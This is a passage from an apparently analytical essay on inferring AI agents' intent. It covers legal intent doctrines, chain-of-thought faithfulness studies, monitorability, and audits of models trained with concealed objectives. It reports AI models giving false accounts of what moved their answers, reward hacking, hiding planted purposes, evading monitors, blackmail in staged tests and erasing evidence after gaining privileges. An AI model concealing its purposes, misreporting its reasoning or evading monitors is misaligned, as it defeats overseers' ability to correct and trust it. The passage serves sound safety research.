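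The agent also has to believe the note. If it doesn't, or if it takes the note as a sign that it is being tested, nothing has been guaranteed from its point of view. Even if the agent believes the note, the test doesn't show whether it knew that it was deleting the only copy of the log. An agent that knew this and one that mistook the log for a spare copy will both stop when the space is guaranteed, because both intended to free space and neither intended to lose the record. The investigator therefore needs a separate test of what the agent knew.

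### Outcomes that are hard to separate from the means

In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. If the causal model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the agent who pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a single variable for both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They think the single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

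The audit log example has the same structure. Erasing the file frees the space and also destroys the record. If the model has separate variables for erasing the file and losing the record, an agent that wants space intends to erase the file, as its means, but doesn't intend to lose the record. If it has only one variable, for "the log is gone", the agent intends to lose the record too. Separate variables seem right here, since an agent that can copy files can easily conceive of erasing one and keeping the record. They also suggest a practical test. Suppose the log is encrypted and the agent learns that somebody has destroyed the only key. The record is lost, but the file still takes up space. An agent that wants space should still delete the file, while one that wants concealment no longer has a reason to. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test could not distinguish these agents because it removed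 the log from the scenario.

The definition is still flawed when the agent values the means for its own sake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so doing so would be enough to stop the student from studying, and the definition implies that the student did not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, but the modeller has to know the right answer before noticing that the variable is missing. Ward and colleagues keep the condition that causes the problem, so their version has the same flaw.

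### What counts as intent in law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, mainly in England and the United States. He distinguishes *direct intent*, where the person aimed for the result, from *oblique intent*, where the result was a side effect that the person knew was virtually certain. His example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The man gains nothing from the passengers' deaths, and he would plant the bomb even if they were going to die anyway. So the causal test classes their deaths as a side effect, but English courts can treat them as intended and convict him of murder.

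Finding that an agent did not intend a harm in the causal sense doesn't clear the agent. Ward and colleagues say their definition covers only direct intent. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to two definitions of this kind. An agent that deletes the log to free up space, knowing that there is no other copy, obliquely intends to destroy the record. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as an aim. Oblique intent is also easier to establish, because nobody has to work out what the agent was ultimately trying to achieve.

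Ashton draws several other requirements from the case law. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, so low odds are no excuse. People also intend their means. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. Foreseeability depends on what the accused foresaw, and Ashton thinks this may be easier to settle for an algorithm than for a person, since investigators can look inside it. That is true of a program that stores explicit predictions, but a language model has no labelled estimate of what will happen to the log, and some reinforcement-learning programs never predict the results of their actions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such programs can still have intentions, because their reward function serves as an attitude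 towards results, but concedes that separating means from side effects then requires causal analysis from outside the program.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent has four conditions: the agent had alternatives, it could observe or infer the result, it could foresee that its act might cause the result, and it aimed at the result. An agent also counts as aiming at a result if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this rule with the case of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and denies wanting to hurt them. But the man with the aircraft bomb could also have stayed at home, so he would directly intend the passengers' deaths, and the distinction between direct and oblique intent would disappear. Even a careful driver could have lowered the risk of an accident by not driving. Ashton acknowledges the problem, noting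 that a car built to avoid all such results might never leave the garage.

### Doing without intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think courts should not look for an AI system's intentions. In their view, current systems have none in the human sense, and a law that requires intent could let the people who use them escape liability. They propose that courts instead presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program should be held to a standard of reasonable care.

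Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states largely to protect their freedom. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. AI programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear. If a language model invents a criminal record for somebody, Ayres and Balkin would therefore compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. The court would ask whether the developer chose training data with care, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users. They add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

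This is a strong argument about compensation. Someone whose reputation is damaged needs to know who will pay, and that need not depend on a theory of what the model wanted. The presumption about foreseeable consequences is harder to accept. The tort rule they cite in support is narrower, since it applies only when the actor *knows* that a result is substantially certain. English criminal law once went further and treated the natural consequences of an act as intended. According to Ashton, this rule did not last long, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. The presumption would blur similar distinctions in the case of the audit log, whose loss is foreseeable whether the agent wanted to free space, wanted to conceal something or failed to look for a second copy.

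Some norms would lose nothing under this approach, while others would need a substitute:

| Norm | What could replace the question of intent | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Never delete an audit log" | Nothing is needed | Nothing |
| Negligence and strict liability | Nothing is needed | Nothing |
| "Never knowingly destroy the only copy of a record" | Reasonable care to check for another copy | The difference between knowing and careless destruction |
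| "Delete records only for maintenance" | A list of permitted deletions | Any control over why the agent makes a permitted deletion |
| The ban on spoofing in financial markets | Limits on cancelling orders | The difference between sham orders and honest ones |

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Traders also cancel orders for honest reasons, so a cancellation alone doesn't show a breach. The causal test could help distinguish the two cases. If the price were certain to move anyway, a spoofing program would have no reason to place the order, while a program whose goal was to buy might still place it. Ashton gives deceit and constitutional claims of racial discrimination as other areas where the law requires intent. If nobody can attribute intent to a system that makes decisions, such a claim may fail before a court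 considers the harm.

These norms still apply to people who use AI for a forbidden purpose. Ayres and Balkin would find the required malice in someone who prompts a model for damaging material about a public figure without caring whether it is true. They leave a gap when no person had the forbidden purpose, as when a trading program learns by itself that sham orders are profitable.

Others would keep intent for such cases. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine, without making the system a legal person. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) considers it reasonable to hold manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally than if they do so by negligence or accident. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers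 to design agents that obey human laws. Many of those laws have a mental element, so developers would need some working equivalent of intent before any harm occurred. A developer deciding whether to put the agent back on the server also needs one, because a mistake and an attempt at concealment call for different safeguards.

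## Hints in test questions: whether written reasoning names what moved the answer

A compliance check that uses an agent's stated purpose depends on the agent's written reasoning being accurate. Researchers can test this accuracy when they set up the task themselves and so know what changed the model's behaviour.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

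Suppose a model answers B, then answers D when the same question includes a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint very probably changed the answer, whatever reasons the model writes. A model can also switch answers by chance. It then has no influence to report, and counting it as silent about the hint makes it look less candid than it is.

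When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Both models date from early 2025. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. When this training made models exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

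### What counts as naming the hint

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer chosen at random. The five types that add text to the question changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to measure whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the stricter method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. The looser method searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

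| Hint | What the model reads | Acknowledged, strict | Acknowledged, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
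| Unethical information | Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint always put the chosen answer first in the list. It changed only 186 answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.

The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A model can write that a professor favours D, say it will work the problem out itself, and then answer D. A search for phrases counts this as an acknowledgement, although the model doesn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer. An automated compliance check that looked only for words related to a purpose could make the same mistake.

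On the strict measure, the overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model may have been updated. Even one model therefore has no single rate at which its written reasoning is accurate.

The models acknowledged rule-breaking hints more often than social pressure. This is only limited encouragement for a compliance check, because Young's hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, and a model may be more likely to disclose following an instruction than cheating on its own initiative.

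An auditor who reads only an agent's final report would also miss most of what the agent wrote about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that the reasoning and the answer diverged in this way in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer.

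In a model's maxim, a hint usually belongs to the circumstances as the model sees them, not to its purpose. A model that follows the professor's hint may still be trying to answer correctly. The experiment therefore shows whether the written reasoning mentions a fact that the model responded to, but a compliance check also needs to establish the model's purpose. The experiment has also become less informative because recent models often ignore the hints, which leaves no influence for their reasoning to mention.

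### Answers moved by the model's own values

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, replaced the hint with something the model might care about. They asked models for estimates such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user added that they had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should give an estimate on the good cause's side half the time. Using both versions cancels out any effect the threshold has simply by being a number in the prompt.

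The bias is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that led to the good donation. It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (p was about 90%) and 0.16 for GPT-5.6 (p was 58%).

The models described in very different ways what they were doing. Qwen3.6 wrote that it should aim for a number above the threshold to support the good cause. In a run where the good cause needed fewer than 40 million spots, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would ignore the bet and give its honest estimate, but then revised that estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million.

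A single run can't prove that the bet moved the answer, because an unbiased estimate can also land on the good side. Betley and colleagues therefore calculate how many runs must have been biased, then assume that as many of these as possible were the runs with the most candid reasoning. Suppose a model with a bias of 0.8 lands on the good side in 90 of 100 runs. About 80 of these were biased, and the other ten landed there without bias. Suppose also, with an invented split, that 50 of the 90 deny a bias, while the other 40 admit one, mention a possible one or leave the subject out. Even if all of those 40 were biased, at least 40 of the denials came from biased runs and were false. The method can show that a model's stated purposes are unreliable, but it can't identify which transcripts contain the false denials.

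False denials made up a large share of the Claude models' bias, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often admitted theirs. For models with closed weights, Betley and colleagues mostly had only summaries of the reasoning. They also examined the raw reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and found admissions of the influence even less often there than in the summaries. They developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models first, so the results don't rank developers fairly. A low score may also mean only that a model has weaker preferences about the outcome.

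The exact purpose of the bias is harder to identify. The bias stayed high when the researchers dropped the bad cause, and it was at or near its highest when one side of the threshold only meant that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. "Supporting good causes" is therefore too narrow, and an investigator who had tested only the donation would have missed this.

In a more realistic task, a user asked for research papers to help them choose between an interesting job and a better-paid one at another company. In 50% of runs where the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting. It cited the paper in 15% of runs where the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. When Anthropic made the offer, 57.6% of the model's reasoning summaries mentioned a possible conflict of interest, while most of the other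 models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time. Such a mention warns the user without revealing that the selection of papers had changed.

### Omitted purposes, false purposes and lack of access

An agent may not state its purpose in its reasoning. Suppose the agent that deleted the audit log wrote only a list of file sizes and then the command. A check of the rule "delete records only for maintenance" should then return no verdict, because the reasoning gives no purpose. But a reviewer may infer one from the task, which was to free disk space, and pass the deletion as maintenance. An agent may also leave out circumstances. If it never mentions backups, it may still have known it was deleting the only copy.

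A false purpose does more damage, because the check then returns a verdict that may be wrong. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities, and gave them a tool that returns the current time to a millionth of a second. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every response, yet its choices still correlated with its stated preferences at 0.53, compared with 0.82 without any tool. It often decided how to turn the number into a choice only after seeing the number. With a tool that flips a coin, where heads naturally stands for the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14. An auditor could tell from the order of the steps that the model chose its rule after seeing the number, without having to judge the claim that the choice was random.

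Earlier parts of the reasoning may also contradict the purpose given at the end. In Taraz and colleagues' simulated company, 41 agents made false claims to get the assignment they wanted, and 20 of them had first written that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 then talked themselves out of that doubt, and 12 came to treat the claim as true. Someone who read only the last lines before the message would have found an apparently sincere reason. Telling agents never to lie did not reduce false claims. The number made without any acknowledgement rose from 9 to 16 per 100 agents, though Taraz and colleagues consider this a small effect.

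The researchers also tested a stated reason directly. Some agents said that an employee could not take a task because she had another commitment at 4 pm. When they removed her private wish to avoid a colleague, the agents usually asked to move that commitment, so the commitment was not what had kept her from the task.

Finally, the model may be unable to detect what moved its answer. Betley and colleagues think that Claude may have intended to give an unbiased estimate and been unable to detect that it was failing. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such a gap is possible. The researchers could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the decision changed in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on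 the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. This shows that a model can give fluent reasons for a decision that had another cause. It doesn't show that ordinary explanations are invented afterwards, because the model had no way of knowing that the researchers had intervened.

A check that relies on such a statement gets the purpose wrong, just as it would with a lie. But a model that lacks access will probably give the same answer when asked again, and training it to be more honest won't help. Its reasoning may contain no doubts or contradictions for a reviewer to find. The reviewer would also be wrong to conclude that the model had deceived anyone, which matters if a norm forbids misleading auditors.

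Written reasoning often doesn't show whether a model is lying about what moved its answer or has no access to it, and Claude's revised giraffe estimates fit both explanations. The random choices are less ambiguous, because there the reasoning often directly contradicted what the model told the user. An investigator judging only the deletion may not need to know which explanation is right, since they have to establish its purpose by other means either way. Claude Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation may be a separate case, in which the reasoning accurately reports a false belief.

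### Treating the reasoning as evidence

Someone checking an agent's compliance can treat its reasoning as evidence without accepting the purpose it states. The test is then how much a reader could predict from the reasoning, a property researchers call *monitorability*. In its reasoning about the giraffes, Claude denied any bias but kept returning to the threshold, which could make a careful reader suspicious.

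Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In each test, a second model acts as the monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, measure whether the model's behaviour changes, and ask whether the monitor can detect that influence in the reasoning.
- **Process tests** ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task.
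- **Outcome-property tests** ask whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response.

Intervention tests most closely resemble the hint experiment, but they have to allow for behaviour that would have occurred anyway. Suppose a model games a task in 80% of runs with a hint and 20% without it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 gamed runs in which it was present, or 75%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of these gamed runs that the monitor attributes to the hint by that minimum, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 60% of them to the hint scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

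This score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a measure that, in its simplest form, multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Following Guan and colleagues, the report also selects the questions on which an intervention works, then estimates the effect from fresh runs. Reusing the first runs would overstate the effect, because the selection favours questions where chance exaggerated it, and the monitor would then seem to miss influence that was never there.

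Monitorability has a better theoretical basis than candour. On a sufficiently hard task, a model may have to write out the relevant reasoning to succeed, whether or not it is inclined to disclose it. Betley and colleagues credit this argument to Korbak and colleagues and Emmons and colleagues. They accept it and say that their own findings don't necessarily undermine it. Estimating giraffe spots is easy enough that bias can enter the answer without an explicit plan. In their intervention test on the donation task, the Claude models were generally the least monitorable, much as they had been the least candid.

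The argument is probably of little help with the audit log, because deleting one file takes a single command and an agent could choose to do it without writing down why. A plan to alter several systems and keep their records consistent would need far more reasoning, so the transcript would be more likely to show the agent's purpose.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model in September 2026, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card, OpenAI's longer safety document, calls the decrease substantial and reports it at most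 output lengths.

OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and takes this to mean that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the decline extends beyond adversarial tests. The system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, says that Astra's reasoning also contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour in OpenAI's standard evaluations.

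Greater control over the reasoning is not necessarily the cause. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two properties across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of test. Astra's design has also drawn attention. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore compute more without writing more. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

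In a compliance check, lower monitorability makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocence. In the earlier calculation with two explanations, the deletion of the log alone raised the probability of concealment to 76%. Suppose the investigator then reads the chain of thought and finds nothing suspicious, and that an agent doing maintenance would never write anything suspicious. The probability of concealment falls to 39% if a concealing agent reveals itself in 80% of runs, but only to 61% if it does so in 50%. These rates are invented, and an investigator would need rates measured for the model in question before treating a lack of suspicious reasoning as evidence of innocence.

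## A model trained with a concealed objective, and the audits that looked for it

Researchers could check what models wrote about hints because they had planted the hints themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted a purpose in a model through training. They also trained the model not to reveal the purpose, then asked four teams who did not know it to find it.

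### Planting the purpose

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can raise its score by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues wanted a language model that would do whatever it believed reward models scored highly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a version of the model built on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first read invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford paper listing 52 preferences said to be shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others could cause harm, such as a dislike of answers that tell users to see a doctor. The model was then trained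 to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

The two stages supply different parts of a maxim. The documents gave the model a belief about its circumstances, for example that reward models like chocolate, and the later training taught it to add chocolate. The purpose connecting the belief to the act is to get high scores. A model that had only learned 47 habits would have no reason to act on the other five preferences, but a model pursuing high scores would. An auditor who knew the list could therefore test the model on those five to see whether it had a purpose or only a set of habits.

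The teams did not have the list. Marks and colleagues wanted to know whether auditors could find the purpose with *black-box* access, which means sending prompts and reading replies, or *white-box* access, which includes the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth missed a purpose that was there, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no concealed purpose, and weaker still if the auditors could only prompt the model. In a similar exercise in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

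Auditors with black-box access can still get around some training in concealment. Marks and colleagues trained a chat model to conceal its objective when writing the assistant's side of a conversation, so they also had it write the user's next message. This can reveal information that the model leaves out when it answers as the assistant.

### Sparse autoencoders

White-box auditors have to make sense of the numbers in a model's activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has numbers and so has to overlap them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of them:

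h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so nearly all of the weights f are zero for any given activation. The training does not require the directions to mean anything to a person. Somebody has to label them afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each direction is most active and looking for what those texts have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the usual test of a label is whether it predicts when the direction will be active. A label for something merely correlated with the direction's real role can pass that test.

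Changing the model is a better test of the labels. Lindsey and colleagues, using a related tool, asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" direction and put in one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should if the labels were correct.

A sparse autoencoder's usefulness in the audit of the concealed purpose depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Bricken and colleagues had AI agents do the audit. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on general data. It had a direction for chocolate in recipes, which describes what the model did, but none for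 the biases of reward models, which would have explained why.

### AuditBench

Once people know a model's hidden objective, they can't audit that model again, and auditing one model teaches little about others. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to avoid both problems. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each resulting model not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 56 models. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions from the target model, and another model rewrote the replies that revealed the behaviour. The milder method trained the target on the rewritten replies, and the stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

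The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
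| Having the target write the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

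The auditing agent was partly responsible for the failures. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out directions for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing targets towards honesty made the audits worse, because it often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then pursued. A sparse autoencoder did help with another target, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

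These rates measure whether an auditor can describe a behaviour. For most of the 14 behaviours, the correct answer contains only that description. "Always flatters the user" is correct whether the model flatters out of habit or to win trust. A few descriptions also include a purpose, such as secretly wanting users to become attached, but the benchmark doesn't separately score whether the auditor established it.

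### Turning activations into paragraphs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the *natural language autoencoder*, which outputs ordinary English instead of the list of labelled directions that a sparse autoencoder produces. It consists of two models, both adapted from the one under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and produces an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text lets the reconstructor recover h more exactly.

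This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They scored the reconstructions by the share of the variation in activations they captured, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

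They then repeated the audit of the concealed purpose with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know of the original exercise. With the new tool, the agent could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the tool's explanations at points along the answer, and found that they described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases".

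Two features of the set-up make this weaker evidence of the model's purpose. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained what the model had learned about the Oxford paper. When it named the paper, it may have done so from memory instead of finding the name in the activation. This matters to an auditor who wants to know what was behind a particular recipe, though not to one who only wants to know whether the model has a secret. The marking scheme also counted a report as successful if it established that the model *knew* of its biases as a documented phenomenon. That knowledge doesn't establish motive, since someone can know that judges like chocolate and still add it because it tastes good.

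### Checking the explanations

The explanations often contain false claims, which researchers call *confabulations*. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records cited a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more often true than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable. They therefore read explanations for themes and confirm what they find by other means. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's aims can't be checked by looking them up.

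In one check, the researchers edited an explanation to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the explanation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then ended the rhyme on "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

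Another experiment came closer to identifying a purpose. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. They conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affected the choice, but argue that this state could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards a certain output, since steering would have the same effect in each case. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

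Šekrst and Geld's general objection is that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly, just as a nickname can identify a person without being true of them. Experiments in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) support this objection. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it won only 56 to 64% of comparisons against fluent alternatives that changed one to four of its claims to false ones, where guessing would give 50%.

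Longer training may not fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard method makes explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their models. But Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made claims about the text substantially more accurate by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training.

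Another of Bazzani and Mossing's results matters more for inferring purposes. They gave the model Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions in which a black square marked the correct answer, then one question with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error, and tested whether a judge could tell this from the explanation alone. Performance on this test improved early in training and then levelled off. A better design improved most other scores but not this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other conditions. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools of this kind, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

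If they are right, the limitation affects purposes more than beliefs. The causal test of intention depends on what the agent would have done if an outcome had been guaranteed, so an investigator may have to guarantee that outcome and run the agent again, no matter how good the tools for reading activations become.

### A concept, a disposition or a purpose

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words. For each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the model's chance of writing it, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to capture the model's general readiness to write the word, rather than its readiness in one context. The resulting *Jacobian lens* turns an activation into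 a ranked list of words.

The word "fake" came up in three different cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive. Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that testers had planted to defame Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some code and was about to invent one and present it as real. Only the invented bug was the model's own deception. In a maxim, the staged scenario and the planted results belong to the circumstances as the model took them to be, while the invention belongs to the act. An auditor can't tell from the word alone whether it refers to the circumstances or the act.

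Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model with the concealed purpose. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words as the model began to answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the concealed purpose. This is good evidence that the two models differ, but words that appear before every answer can't by themselves explain a particular answer. They seem more likely to reflect a standing disposition, or a description the model has of itself. However, the words appeared somewhat more often for requests that touched on a planted preference, such as a recipe for banana bread.

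A second planted model suggests that such words can come from training on documents alone. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained it on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and it then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" before the reinforcement learning began. An auditor who took those words as proof of a purpose would have reached that conclusion before the model had learned to cheat.

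Removing a concept is more informative than finding it. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model's view of its circumstances had therefore been one thing restraining it, but not the only one, since in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The odd-number experiment also concerned what the model took to be true, in that case about which answers earned a reward. So far, these tools have produced better evidence about what a model takes its circumstances to be than about its purposes.

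In its audit of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a case similar to the deleted log. The model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the natural language explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. An investigator could therefore hypothesize that the model acted on the concealment maxim, and test this by running it again with the same leftover files but nothing incriminating in them, to see whether it still cleaned up.

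Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do routine processing without these representations, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them too. If an agent had already deleted hundreds of logs, the lens might not show why it deleted another.

### Do planted purposes resemble natural ones?

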